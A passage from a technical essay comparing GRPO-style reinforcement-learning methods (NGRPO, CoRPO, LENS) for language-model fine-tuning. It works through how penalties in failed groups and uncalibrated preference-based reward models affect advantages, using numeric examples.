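The damage could well be worse in failed groups. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so a correct opening step that appears in all eight responses gets roughly no net push in a mixed group. In a failed group under NGRPO, all eight responses push that step down, by a total of 2.8 before averaging. CoRPO has the same problem. LENS mostly avoids it by centering the rewards of a failed group, which is a good argument for centering even though it reinforces some mistakes.

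Penalties alone can move a model in a consistent direction, so the claim that they give no direction is only partly right, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They recorded what a model wrote at the end of training, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether the penalties, taken alone, were moving the model toward those final responses or away from them. When two small Llama models were trained on penalties alone to forget certain facts, the penalties moved them steadily toward their final responses, though this doesn't mean those responses were good.

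With PPO and GRPO, the positive updates moved the model toward its final responses and the penalties moved it away from them. The researchers took this to mean that penalties keep the policy exploring. The measurement can't confirm that, because moving away from the final responses could lead to better or worse ones. Adjusting the strength of the penalties during training improved results on every task they tried, which is more convincing evidence.

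One schedule for GRPO strengthens the penalties as more groups succeed on every sample. NGRPO does nearly the opposite, adding the largest penalties when a group does worst. Each method beat plain GRPO in its own paper's tests, so it is still unclear when strong penalties work best.

These studies support using moderate penalties alongside positive updates. They give much less support to training only on failed groups, where nothing reinforces the correct steps in the failed responses.

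### When the reward comes from human preferences

Most of these experiments checked responses against a known right answer. For advice or an essay, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Such a model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so the advantages in a failed group are rarely all zero. GRPO will then reinforce the least bad responses, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences. For example, scores of (−2.00, −2.01, −1.99, −2.00) give the third response an advantage of +1.41, but according to the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer it to the worst of the four only 50.5 percent of the time. Leaving out the division avoids this magnification.

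Replacing the baseline is harder, because the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons include an unknown constant for each prompt. GRPO cancels that constant by subtracting the group mean, which helps when the constant is meaningless. CoRPO compares scores with a threshold, so the constant can change the result. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt three points too high, the failed group (−2, −2, −1, −2) becomes (1, 1, 2, 1), and CoRPO reinforces the third response just as GRPO would. If the reward model scores four acceptable responses too low, CoRPO penalizes all of them, which is probably the worse mistake.

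Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to choose the threshold when rewards aren't calibrated. They suggest setting it near the nominal cutoff for a correct answer and near the average reward on prompts of medium difficulty. But the average reward depends on how good the current model is, and is a poor measure of what people would accept. Reject-all choices or thumbs-down labels would be a better basis for the threshold, as long as the developer corrects for who gives them and for rising standards.

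NGRPO needs a maximum reward, which a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't have. A model that predicts ratings from 0 to 4 does, but then NGRPO compares ordinary responses with an imaginary perfect one. For ratings of (2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0), the imaginary 4 raises the mean to 3.2 and all four responses get a penalty, even if people would be satisfied with a 3. LENS doesn't need a maximum, but it still needs a way to tell which responses failed.

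A little evidence suggests that penalties work similarly with learned rewards. The PPO experiments in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* used a reward model trained on preferences, and the penalties again pulled against the final responses. Adjusting the penalties' strength raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval. But PPO computes its advantages with a separate network instead of a group mean, so these runs don't show what happens when a whole group fails.

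A developer with only a rough threshold could use it more cautiously by setting positive advantages to zero for responses below it and leaving GRPO's other advantages unchanged. The group (−2, −2, −1, −2) would then have advantages of (−0.25, −0.25, 0, −0.25) before scaling. If the threshold were too high, some acceptable responses would not be reinforced, but the penalties would be no larger than in ordinary GRPO. None of the experiments above tested this.
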